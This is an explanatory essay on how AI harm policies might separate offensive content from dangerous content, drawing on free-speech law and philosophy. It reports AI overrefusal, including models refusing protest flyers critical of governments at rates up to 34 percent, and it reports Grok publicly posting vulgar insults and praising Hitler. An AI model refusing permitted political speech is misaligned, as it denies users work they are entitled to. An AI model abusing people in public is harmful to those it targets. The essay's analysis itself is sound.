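# Separating offensiveness from dangerousness in AI harm policies

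## The four kinds of harm and the systems that police them

Companies that run general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, publish rules on what people may use those models for. The rules forbid harassment and hateful abuse, as well as help with explosives, biological weapons and computer break-ins. Such content can be bad because of its effect on the person who reads it or because of what a reader might go on to do. Courts in the United States and Europe have long applied different tests to speech that insults, speech that incites and speech that helps someone commit a crime, whereas AI companies often police all of it with the same training and filters. Separating offensiveness from dangerousness means asking which kind of harm a piece of content could cause, then fitting the rule and the penalty to that harm.

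### Offense, insult, incitement and uplift

Offense is the hurt, disgust or anger people feel when they encounter content, apart from anything it leads people to do. An insult is abuse aimed at a particular person. In both cases, reading the words is enough to cause the harm, which can be serious. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which describes how the company polices its models, lists psychological harm alongside physical, economic and societal harm and harm to individual autonomy. Offensive content can therefore be harmful even when it isn't dangerous.

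Incitement means urging others to commit violence or another crime. The harm comes only if a listener acts, so the audience and the timing matter. A call to burn down a building is more dangerous when made to an angry crowd outside it than when spoken by a character in a novel.

Capability uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the best other means they have. The person already wants to cause the harm, and developers test models before release to try to estimate how much they add to what a library, a search engine or a knowledgeable friend could provide. Tone has no bearing on uplift, so a dry paragraph of chemistry can provide much more of it than a page of obscene ranting, which may provide none.

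Content can therefore be offensive without being dangerous, and the other way round:

| | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Not offensive** | A cake recipe | A courteous request for help with a weapon |
| **Offensive** | A crude joke about a politician | A message that abuses someone and sets out a plan to attack them |

A filter for offensive language and a filter for danger would give the same result on the cake recipe and the abusive plan, but different results on the joke and the courteous request. Someone who wants a weapon has every reason to ask politely, perhaps while posing as a student or a safety officer, and a filter for offensive language would miss that request. The same filter would flag the joke, even though it is harmless. Abusive language is still some evidence of danger, because threats are often abusive, but it is probably weak evidence, since plenty of people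 swear about politicians without planning to harm them.

Researchers do not share a vocabulary for harmful content, so two models' scores for it may measure quite different things. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) sorts "harmful content" into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias. Politely worded weapon instructions fit none of these categories. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by a team at a Singapore government agency, uses finer categories. It defines insults as text that demeans people without reference to a legally protected trait such as race or religion. It also splits "hateful" text into two levels, with derogatory stereotypes on the lower level and explicit calls for violence against a protected group on the upper. This separates offense from incitement, though both levels share the "hateful" label.

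### Where a company can act

The most visible layer is the usage policy, a company's published rules on what its AI may be used for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, has separate headings for weapons, for inciting violence or hateful behavior, and for cruel or abusive conduct. An earlier Anthropic policy grouped threats, instructions for violent acts and hate speech under "Violent, hateful, or threatening content." OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list harassment, hate-based violence and weapons development together as forbidden uses. Publishing these rules doesn't by itself stop anyone from breaking them, but it informs users of what is forbidden and gives the people who build the other layers a standard to work toward.

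Developers also train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that "could meaningfully enable violence," while still answering neutral questions about violence asked for historical or educational reasons. The models are supposed to leave operational detail out of those answers. When Anthropic staff find harmful outputs, they can work with Claude's fine-tuning teams to change the reward model, which scores answers during training.

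Training of this kind works inconsistently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recorded an example from April 2023. ChatGPT refused to write an advertisement falsely claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer, but on the same day it wrote him one making the same claim about aspirin, after he asked for it "for fun." The aspirin advertisement is surely riskier, since somebody might believe it. Models have improved greatly since then, but the example shows why companies do not rely on training alone.

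A safety classifier is an automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. It is separate from the model that answers. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models and can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm. When a classifier flags a message, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that steers the model's replies, or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A company can also send the request to a less capable model, a step known as fallback. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files.

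What the classifier blocks may differ from what the policy prohibits. Anthropic tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation." It also lets some people apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Much work in those fields is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A classifier cannot always tell a defender from an attacker using only the text of a request.

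The last layer acts on the person. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at a flagged conversation in context, along with the user's behavior over time, and can ban the user and any other accounts they hold. Users can appeal. When conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police, and it does not require the user to have named a target, a means and a time. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers many kinds of violation, such as use from regions Anthropic does not serve, so it does not show how many of those users were dangerous.

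Mistakes have much more serious consequences at each successive layer. Wrongly refusing a joke wastes a minute of the user's time, a mistaken ban can cut someone off from a tool they use for work, and a mistaken police visit is worse still. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police depends only on danger, so harassment with no sign of coming violence can get a user banned but does not meet that threshold.

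### Overrefusal and missed danger

These systems can go wrong in two ways. Overrefusal is refusing, blocking or downgrading a harmless request. Missed danger is answering, or failing to act on, a request that contributes to serious harm.

Dangerous requests are presumably rare, which makes overrefusal hard to avoid even with a good classifier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then flags 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of its flags are mistakes. This is one reason to have human reviewers check flags before anyone is banned. It also explains why Anthropic, whose classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), says it must limit "enforcement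 on benign content".

Engineers can usually trade overrefusal against missed danger by making a classifier stricter or laxer, but only if the classifier tracks the right property. A classifier that responds mainly to offensive wording will flag a crude joke more readily than a polite request for a weapon, however strict it is, and making it stricter mostly leads to more refused jokes. A company that uses such a classifier can have a lot of overrefusal and missed danger at the same time.

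Political criticism is an obvious place to look for overrefusal, because it often offends somebody and is seldom dangerous. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders around the world. On average the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. When Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic has since replaced, refused to write a protest flyer, it gave among its reasons that such material "could be inflammatory or escalate tension," which combines a worry about offense with one about incitement. The Board used few prompts, could not identify the cause of the gap, and warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account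 of why it refused. Still, 34 percent is a high refusal rate for requests that are much less dangerous than a request for a weapon.

### The First Amendment and Article 10

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that speech restrictions by private entities usually raise no First Amendment question. OpenAI can therefore prohibit ChatGPT from writing insults that Congress could not outlaw.

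The First Amendment strongly protects speech from government restriction. The exceptions are a few narrow categories, and the Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) lists eight: obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, fighting words, true threats, speech integral to criminal conduct, and child sexual abuse material. A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Fighting words are words likely to provoke the average person to retaliate. The list does not include offensive speech as such or hate speech, meaning speech that attacks people for a protected trait. The Supreme Court has also declined to add violent entertainment or depictions of animal cruelty. When a law restricts protected speech because of its content, the government must normally prove that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest,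 and it seldom succeeds.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a different build. It grants everyone freedom of expression and then, in a second paragraph, sets out when states may limit it. The Council of Europe, the organization behind the Convention, breaks this down into a three-part test:

1. The law must provide for the restriction, in terms people can find and whose effect they can foresee.
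2. The restriction must pursue an aim on the Article's list, which includes public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the reputation or rights of others.
3. It must be necessary in a democratic society, which brings in proportionality. Scottish Human Rights Commission's *Article 10*, a page of guidance for local authorities, puts this plainly as the minimum necessary to meet the aim.

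According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025), the Article protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb," and courts must read its exceptions strictly. But those exceptions include "the rights of others," so a European state can justify punishing some abuse of groups that American law allows. An American court asks early on whether the speech belongs to an unprotected category, while a European court weighs the particular restriction against its aim. Article 10 applies to states, although the Court has held that a state must sometimes step in to protect expression between private parties, such as an employee and an employer.

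### Why a private company might borrow from either

Neither text limits what an AI company can forbid its own model to write, and whether a model's output counts as speech is unsettled. A company can also have good reasons to set different rules. A refusal doesn't send anyone to jail, and the user can try another model. A business may want its product to be civil. Courts also work slowly and after the event, with evidence about who spoke and why, while a classifier has to label a message during a conversation.

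*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues for borrowing from law, partly because companies write most of the policies their models follow, with little public input. Laws in a democracy ideally come out of open and accountable processes, and lawyers have fairly robust methods for balancing conflicting interests. The paper proposes law as a lower bound on how AI systems behave, to be used alongside other approaches. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, adds that hundreds of millions of people now get information through these systems. It accepts that safeguards are necessary, and judges them by whether the limits are clearly defined and proportionate.

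Current policies do not do well on that test. The position paper *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (2026) applies a three-part test, much like Europe's, from a United Nations treaty to the disinformation rules of eight leading providers. It finds vague prohibitions, incompletely stated theories of harm, and little discussion of milder alternatives. An AI company has many such alternatives before acting against an account, including answering without the operational detail, steering the reply or blocking a single message. Under American law, a government that restricts speech must also show that the harm it fears is real and "not merely conjectural." A company could apply the same requirement to its own rules on both weapons and insults.

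A company can use these questions without adopting the courts' thresholds. It may bar its model from writing slurs, even though American law mostly protects them. It can still classify that rule as one about offense, enforce it with a refusal, and reserve bans and police reports for conduct that warrants them.

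## Offense and insult

A company that bars its model from writing slurs or crude jokes usually cannot justify the rule as preventing danger, so the hurt these cause has to be reason enough. Philosophers disagree about when hurt justifies a ban, at least when the state imposes it, and American and European judges have answered quite differently.

### Mill and Feinberg

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce a person only "to prevent harm to others." He did not count outrage at someone else's opinions as harm. He also rejected a rule that would allow any opinion as long as it was expressed temperately, because people take offense whenever an attack on their views is powerful and hard to answer. But he thought circumstances could make words harmful. A newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities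 could punish a man for saying it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Sex on a park bench harms nobody in Mill's sense, yet he agreed that the state could forbid public indecency, and he thought the subject needed no long discussion. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1985) devoted a book to it, *Offense to others*. Under his offense principle, preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though other reasons can outweigh it. In his main illustration, a passenger on an imaginary bus ride sits through a series of revolting scenes. None of them injures her, but she can escape only by getting off and arriving late. Feinberg thinks the other riders are imposing on her, much as a noisy neighbor would.

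To decide a case, Feinberg weighs the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts, and how widely people of ordinary sensitivity would share it. The offense counts for less if people can easily avoid the sight or sound, and for almost nothing if they consented to it. Reasonableness depends on the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its value to society, whether he could do it elsewhere, and whether he is acting out of spite. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example of alternatives on both sides: a bus passenger offended by a couple could take a different bus, and the couple could go to a private room. In Feinberg's view, offense at an opinion itself, however great, cannot justify suppressing it, although an offensive manner of expressing it sometimes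 can.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a crude joke about a politician. Only the user reads the answer, and he consented to it by asking and could have avoided it by not asking. Other people might find the joke revolting, but they will see it only if he shows it to them, as he could with a joke he made up himself. The joke may have little value, but there is almost nothing to weigh against that value.

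The result changes if he wants two hundred abusive messages to send to a former girlfriend. She has not consented, she cannot easily avoid them, and his motive is spite. It also changes if a shop's customer-service bot swears at someone who only wanted a refund. The joke might well be cruder than the messages or the bot's swearing. A company that followed Feinberg would therefore consider who asked for the words and who will read them before considering how rude they are.

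Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accepts Feinberg's premise that being offended can impair a person's liberty, but still resists regulation. He argues that rules against offense can make people quicker to take it, and so increase the thing they are meant to reduce. How strong that effect is would be hard to measure. It is a reason for caution about any rule whose only evidence of success is that more people complain. (Jeremy Waldron's defense of hate-speech laws rests on dignity instead of hurt feelings, so Simpson's objection does not dispose of it.)

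### The American cases

American law came closest to punishing offense as such in *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942). Walter Chaplinsky, a Jehovah's Witness who had been distributing religious literature in Rochester, New Hampshire, called the city marshal a "God damned racketeer" and a "damned Fascist." The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. It defined fighting words as those that "inflict injury or tend to incite an immediate breach of the peace," a definition that includes the hurt an insult causes as well as the violence it might provoke.

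Later decisions kept the fighting-words exception for words likely to provoke immediate violence, but mostly dropped it for words that only hurt the listener. In *Gooding v. Wilson* (1972), an antiwar protester had insulted a police officer and threatened to kill him. Georgia convicted him under a law against "opprobrious words or abusive language." The Supreme Court struck the law down because Georgia's courts had applied it to words that would not provoke anyone to immediate violence. The Court has not upheld a fighting-words conviction since *Chaplinsky*. A chatbot's reply would be unlikely to qualify as fighting words, because the user is not face to face with a speaker he could attack.

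*Cohen v. California* (1971) dealt with offense to bystanders. Paul Cohen walked through a Los Angeles courthouse, with women and children present, in a jacket that read "Fuck the Draft," and a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace by "offensive conduct." The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4. Cohen had not aimed the words at anyone, so they were not fighting words, and people who disliked the jacket could look away. Justice John Marshall Harlan added that the government has no principled way to decide which words are too crude for the public, since "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric." He also thought that people often choose words for their emotional force, so banning a word would suppress part of the message.

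*Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a famous television preacher, recalled losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for this kind of distress unless the publication contains a false statement of fact, made with knowledge that it was false or reckless disregard for whether it was. The Court refused to make "outrageousness" the test because that would let jurors punish opinions they disliked.

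In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court extended protection to speech that hurt a private family. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers." They stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the church and followed police instructions. Snyder's father saw only the tops of the signs that day and learned what they said from the television news. A jury awarded him millions of dollars. The Court ruled 8–1 for the picketers, mainly because they were in a public place and their signs addressed public matters, such as the conduct of the military and the nation's morals. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the protesters could have made the same points without a vicious attack on a grieving family.

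In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law against registering trademarks that disparage people. The trademark office had used the law to refuse to register The Slants, the name Simon Tam gave his Asian American rock band in order to reclaim a slur. Justice Alito wrote that "giving offense is a viewpoint," and that the government may not favor polite viewpoints over rude ones.

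Whether people can avoid the offensive speech matters in these cases, as it does for Feinberg, but the judges refuse to judge the value of a particular remark. *Falwell* is about public figures and *Snyder* is about public issues, so neither protects someone who torments a classmate over a private matter. An AI company could draw the same distinction, and it would have a better reason to refuse to write two hundred messages about the classmate than a poem mocking a senator.

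### The European cases

The phrase about ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Handyside case* (1976), which the publisher lost. Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with 26 pages on sex. British police seized more than a thousand copies, and a court fined him £50 for possessing obscene books for gain. The European Court accepted that much of the book was accurate and useful. It still found no violation, because the readers were as young as twelve and some passages might have encouraged them to do things that were harmful to them or even illegal.

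It also found that European states had no common view of morals, so it gave each state a margin of appreciation, meaning some leeway to judge for itself whether a restriction is necessary. The later cases about religion were decided on the basis of that leeway.

In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), an art cinema in Innsbruck planned six showings of a satirical film in which God is senile, Christ is a simpleton and the Virgin Mary is promiscuous. Customers had to pay and be at least seventeen, and the cinema's bulletin described the film's attack on Christian belief. A prosecutor began proceedings at the request of the local Catholic diocese, and a court had the film seized before the first public showing. The European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to three, that this did not violate freedom of expression. It held that speakers must avoid expressions about religion that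 are "gratuitously offensive" and contribute nothing to public debate. Because the cinema had advertised the film widely, the Court considered the showing public enough to offend people who stayed at home.

Under Feinberg's test, the cinema should have won easily. The three dissenting judges reasoned much as he would have. They said the audience was small and had fair warning, so religious people could make an informed decision to stay away. They also objected to letting officials decide which speech furthers "progress in human affairs," since officials would apply their own idea of progress.

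*E.S. v. Austria* (2018) concerned a woman who gave seminars on Islam at an institute of the right-wing Freedom Party. She suggested that Muhammad had pedophilic tendencies, based on his marriage to Aisha. An Austrian court fined her €480 for disparaging religious doctrines, and the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of her freedom of expression. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' summary of the case, the Court regarded her remarks as a generalization without a factual basis, not an objective contribution to a debate on child marriage.

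European human rights law gives presidents less protection from insult than it gives prophets. In 2008 Hervé Eon, a French activist, waved a placard at President Nicolas Sarkozy's motorcade that read "Casse toi pov'con," roughly "Get lost, you sad prick." Sarkozy had said the same thing earlier that year to a man who would not shake his hand. A French court gave Eon a suspended fine of €30 for insulting the president. In *Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his freedom of expression, even though the penalty was so small. It treated the placard as political satire and feared that criminal penalties would discourage others from similar satire. France abolished the offense later that year.

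Britain narrowed its law on insults at about the same time. Section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986 made it a crime to use "threatening, abusive or insulting" words where they were likely to cause someone harassment, alarm or distress. In 2005 police in Oxford arrested a student who had asked a mounted officer whether he realized that his horse was gay. Prosecutors dropped the case, but campaigners for reform of the section often cited it. Parliament deleted "insulting" in 2013, and the change took effect in February 2014. The change was modest because "abusive" stayed in, the country's chief prosecutor had already advised that his service could manage without "insulting", and insults meant to cause distress remained an offense under section 4A.

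### Do the religion cases contradict Handyside?

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *E.S. v Austria* has many critics. Bougiakiotis (2018) accuses the Court of double standards over blasphemy laws. If Article 10 protects ideas that shock "any sector of the population," it is hard to see why Tyrolean Catholics or Austrian Muslims should be an exception. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic complains that the Court took Austria's stated aim of protecting religious feelings "at face value." According to the blog Strasbourg Observers, this is unsurprising because the Court had already accepted that aim in *Otto-Preminger-Institut*.

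The Court answers by separating what a speaker says about a religion from how he says it. Believers must tolerate people who deny their faith, and even people who spread doctrines hostile to it. But in extreme cases, an abusive attack can frighten believers out of practicing or expressing their religion, a freedom the Convention also protects. On whether an attack is serious enough, a note from the American Society of International Law quotes the Court's view that states are "in a better position" to tell which statements will disturb religious peace in their own country.

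This would be more convincing if the Court had asked for evidence of the disturbance. The play on which the Innsbruck film was based ran in the same city in 1992, two years before the judgment, and prosecutors investigated several complaints and dropped the matter. Separating manner from substance also doesn't answer Mill's point that a telling attack nearly always seems abusive to its target. The Court has since become more demanding. In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), it found a violation where Poland had fined a pop singer for saying that the Bible's writers were drunk on wine and smoking weed. The Polish courts had not shown that her remarks were likely to stir up religious intolerance or threaten religious peace. That brings the European test closer to a test of danger, though *E.S.* remains good law.

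### Turkey's order against Grok

On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access within Turkey to about 50 posts by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into X. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace. Grok had replied to users with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad, in the same week that it praised Hitler. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that the authorities cited laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. But the blocking order cited national security and public order, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. X removed some of the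 posts and hid others from users in Turkey.

An American court would almost certainly strike down such an order. The posts were not fighting words, and *Falwell* protects lewd mockery of a public figure and his mother, even when deliberately cruel. No exception to the First Amendment covers insults to a prophet or a founding father. Lawyers might argue about whether a chatbot has speech rights, but X, which published the posts, and the people who read them have First Amendment rights of their own.

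The answer is less simple under Article 10, where Turkey has trouble with the first step of the three-part test, foreseeability. *Conclusion and General Assessment*, by the Freedom of Expression Association, a Turkish group that tracks online censorship, reports that judges turned to the national-security power in Article 8/A of the internet law to protect officials' reputations. They did so after the Constitutional Court annulled a separate power to block content that violated personality rights. Someone reading Article 8/A could hardly foresee that it covered rude remarks about the president's mother.

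Whether the order was necessary is harder to predict. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court found a violation after Turkey gave a man a suspended prison sentence of more than eleven months over two Facebook posts mocking Erdoğan. Cyprus Mail's *Top European court says Turkey should change law on insulting president* (2021) reported that the Court also said Turkey should change that law, under which courts had convicted 12,881 people since 2014. But blocking a post is much milder than a prison sentence, and Şorli and Eon were both making a political point. The posts abusing a dead woman have no such point, and those about Muhammad would come under the religion cases, which allow states more restriction. A narrow order that openly relied on insult might therefore be upheld for some of the posts, but the order Turkey made probably would not. A ruling could take a long time, since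 two other challenges to Article 8/A have been pending at the European Court for more than six years.

Under Feinberg's factors, xAI had a better case for removing the posts than Turkey had for blocking them. The users who prompted Grok may have wanted vulgar answers, but Grok replied in public, where others could see the answers without asking for them. The same words in a private chat would have offended far fewer people.

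Turkish courts have also cited national security to block Grok posts that were not in the July order. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) lists four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. The posts concerned allegations of favoritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an irregular academic appointment and fake diplomas.

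## Hatred against groups

A racist poster can hurt the people it describes, and it can encourage someone to attack them. Defenders of European hate-speech laws think it also damages a minority's standing as equal members of society, even if nobody takes offense and no attack follows. Under American law, that damage is mostly not a reason to restrict speech. The definition of hate speech is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* lists four ways to define it: by the harm it causes, its content, intrinsic properties such as the words it uses, or its connection to dignity. A definition based on words puts hate speech close to insult, while one based on violence puts it close to incitement.

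### American law and group libel

The US Supreme Court once allowed states to punish attacks on a group's reputation. In 1950 Joseph Beauharnais, president of the White Circle League of America, handed out leaflets in Chicago urging white people to unite against the "rapes, robberies, knives, guns and marijuana of the negro." A jury convicted him under an Illinois law that banned publications portraying "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in citizens of any race or religion, and he was fined $200. The Court upheld the conviction 5–4 in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952). It treated the leaflet as libel, which the First Amendment did not then protect, so Illinois did not have to show that the leaflet created a "clear and present danger."

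The Supreme Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but several appeals courts have held or strongly suggested that it no longer binds them. One of them struck down the rules that Skokie, an Illinois suburb home to many Holocaust survivors, had used to try to keep out a Nazi march. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh's law blog, no court is known to have applied the decision in recent decades. Many lawyers think *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) destroyed its basis by making it much harder for public officials to win libel cases. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity and Defamation*, finds this reasoning poor, since the Black residents of Chicago were not officials who had agreed to put up with abuse, but he still expects the conviction would fail today. He also notes that prosecutors had used the Illinois law against Jehovah's Witnesses for attacking the Catholic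 Church before they used it against a white supremacist.

A cross-burning case took American law further from Europe's. In June 1990, several teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, allegedly taped broken chair legs into a cross and burned it inside a Black family's fenced yard. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had read the ordinance to cover only unprotected fighting words, but in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) all nine US Supreme Court justices voted to strike it down. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that a city may not ban fighting words only on particular subjects. The ordinance did not cover the same abuse directed at union members, for example. Scalia added that St. Paul could have punished the burning under other laws. American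 prosecutors can therefore charge a cross-burner with arson or making a threat, but not with expressing racial hatred.

### Waldron's argument from assurance

Waldron defends the idea that American courts gave up. He is not trying to change US constitutional law, which he considers more or less impossible. He wants to explain what most other democracies are doing when they ban hate speech, and his argument has roughly five steps:

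1. Everyone has a basic standing as an equal member of society. Waldron calls this dignity, and he means a social and legal status, not self-esteem.
2. People need assurance that others will respect this standing. They should be able to leave home in the morning without expecting strangers to humiliate, exclude or terrorize them.
3. Ordinary citizens provide most of that assurance, mainly by doing nothing to undermine it. The state cannot send an armed escort with every Black customer who enters a shop.
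4. Hateful posters, leaflets and websites undermine it. A minority learns from them that some of its neighbors reject its standing, and other bigots learn that they have company.
5. The assurance is valuable enough, and its loss serious enough, to justify a law against the most vicious of these publications.

Waldron's argument does not depend on hate speech being dangerous or offensive. He says outright that he will not try to show that hate-speech laws reduce violence or discrimination. He thinks a well-drafted law would forbid a leaflet claiming that all Muslims are terrorists, because it attacks the standing of Muslims, but would allow mockery of Muhammad or the Koran, however much it hurts, because that attacks beliefs. By this standard the European Court of Human Rights was wrong to let Austria seize a film to protect Catholics' feelings. Waldron admits that the distinction is delicate,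 because a single poster can cause fear, humiliation and offense at once.

The fourth step is about what people can see around them, so Waldron worries more about print than about a slur shouted in anger. A chatbot that writes a racist joke for one user in private does little of this kind of harm, but it could do a lot by writing a leaflet that the user then delivers to every home in the neighborhood.

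Waldron also wants the law to leave room for dissent. An opponent of antidiscrimination law might reject the principle of equal respect, present a theory of racial inferiority, call a minority no better than animals, or compare its members to rats and cockroaches. A typical hate-speech law would almost certainly ban the comparison to cockroaches but allow the abstract rejection of equal respect. It might ban the racial theory, depending on how hatefully the author expressed it. Australia's law explicitly protects the milder versions by exempting statements made reasonably and in good faith for a genuine academic or artistic purpose.

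### Baker and Dworkin

In *Autonomy and Free Speech* (2011), the American law professor C. Edwin Baker argues that the law must respect each person's authority to make decisions about herself, including the decision to express her values. He accepts that speech can do terrible harm, sometimes more than a crime does, but he focuses on how it does the harm. For example, Alice may convince Carol that Carol's spouse, Betty, is worthless, and Betty may be miserable when Carol leaves. But Alice caused that harm by persuading Carol, who was free to ignore her. Baker would not protect threats or manipulative lies, because they undermine the other person's ability to choose.

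Waldron replies that Baker has assumed what he needs to prove, namely that words cannot destroy important social goods in the way actions can. The reply has some force, because a Jewish family that sees a "Christians only" sign can reject its message completely and still have to wonder which shops will serve them. Baker could answer that the sign is accurate, and that removing it would leave the owner just as bigoted and the family less well informed. Waldron accepts that hate-speech laws drive hatred underground, and says they are meant to, since isolated bigots cannot easily find one another. Whether hiding bigots weakens them is an empirical question that he doesn't settle.

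Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected to silencing racists on democratic grounds. In *A new map of censorship*, Dworkin (1994) argues that a majority may impose its laws on dissenters only if each citizen has "not just a vote but a voice." He thinks the state should protect minorities directly, with laws against discrimination in jobs and housing. If it also silences racists "upstream," while public opinion is still forming, it spoils its justification for enforcing those laws against them. Weinstein (2017), in *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy*, goes further, arguing that a speech ban can in some cases "annihilate" the legitimacy of an antidiscrimination law as applied to the people the ban silenced.

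Dworkin argued that banning hate speech undermines the legitimacy of laws against discrimination. Waldron says that, taken literally, this would mean a British landlord has no duty to obey the law against racial discrimination, because Britain also bans racist abuse. Dworkin meant something milder, and wrote in an email to Waldron that Britain was on balance entitled to enforce such laws, but with "a deficit in legitimacy." Waldron thinks the deficit is tiny if the ban covers only vicious abuse and leaves people other ways to make their point. He adds that the debate over racial equality is finished, so someone who cannot publish a racist leaflet has not lost a say in any open question.

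In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, Dworkin doubted that the debate was finished. Racial issues in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States seemed to him less settled than they had decades before. He also denied that citizens owe one another the respect that a government owes them all. As an atheist, he was deeply offended by the common view that atheists cannot be moral, but he claimed no right to stop people from holding or expressing it. In a just society, he wrote, "I must accept the right of others to hold me in contempt." This is probably his main disagreement with Waldron. If Dworkin is right, nobody has a duty to supply the assurance in Waldron's third step.

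Dworkin's last complaint is practical. He says the racism that wins votes sounds more like "They should all be sent back where they came from." Comparing people to cockroaches is not the danger, in his view, because no party that wants support would talk that way. He was too confident about the cockroach comparison, since a popular Rwandan radio station called Tutsis cockroaches around the time of the 1994 genocide. But he was right that European laws also punish milder language.

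### What the European Court has allowed

Daniel Féret, chairman of Belgium's National Front, campaigned with leaflets that called for sending non-European job-seekers home and resisting the "Islamification" of the country. A Belgian court sentenced him to 250 hours of community service and barred him from standing for office for ten years. In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found, by four votes to three, no violation of his freedom of expression. It held that insulting, ridiculing or slandering a group can amount to incitement to hatred, even without a call for violence or any other crime. The majority thought racist slogans do more damage during an election campaign, whereas Dworkin would presumably have considered that the worst time to silence anyone.

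The Court has applied similar reasoning to sexual orientation. In *Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012), four men helped leave about a hundred leaflets in and on pupils' lockers at a secondary school. The leaflets called homosexuality a "deviant sexual proclivity" and blamed it for the spread of HIV. The Court unanimously upheld the men's convictions. It considered the allegations serious even though they did not urge anyone to commit hateful acts, and it stressed that the pupils were at an impressionable age and could not refuse the leaflets. In *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020), a man responded online to a town's plan for school lessons on sexual orientation, calling homosexuality "disgusting" and using a slur that means sexual deviation. Iceland fined him 100,000 krónur (roughly €700), and the Court rejected his complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

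Waldron's argument fits the leaflets in the school lockers much better than the online comment. Gay pupils at the Swedish school had good reason to wonder who had put the leaflets there and what else they might do. The Icelandic comment was one man's angry reaction to a news story, and its main effect was surely offense. Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2021), in *Hate Speech and the European Court of Human Rights*, call the case law inconsistent and hard to reconcile with *Handyside*. In a 2025 Volokh Conspiracy piece of the same title, Alkiviadou argues that the Court routinely leaves speech unprotected merely because it insults or ridicules a minority.

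The Court sometimes rules against governments. Jens Olaf Jersild, a Danish journalist, broadcast an interview in which members of a racist youth group, the Greenjackets, compared Black people to gorillas. Denmark convicted him of helping them spread their remarks. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the Court ruled by twelve votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, because he had made the program to expose and explain racism, not to promote it. The Greenjackets themselves were not protected for making the remarks.

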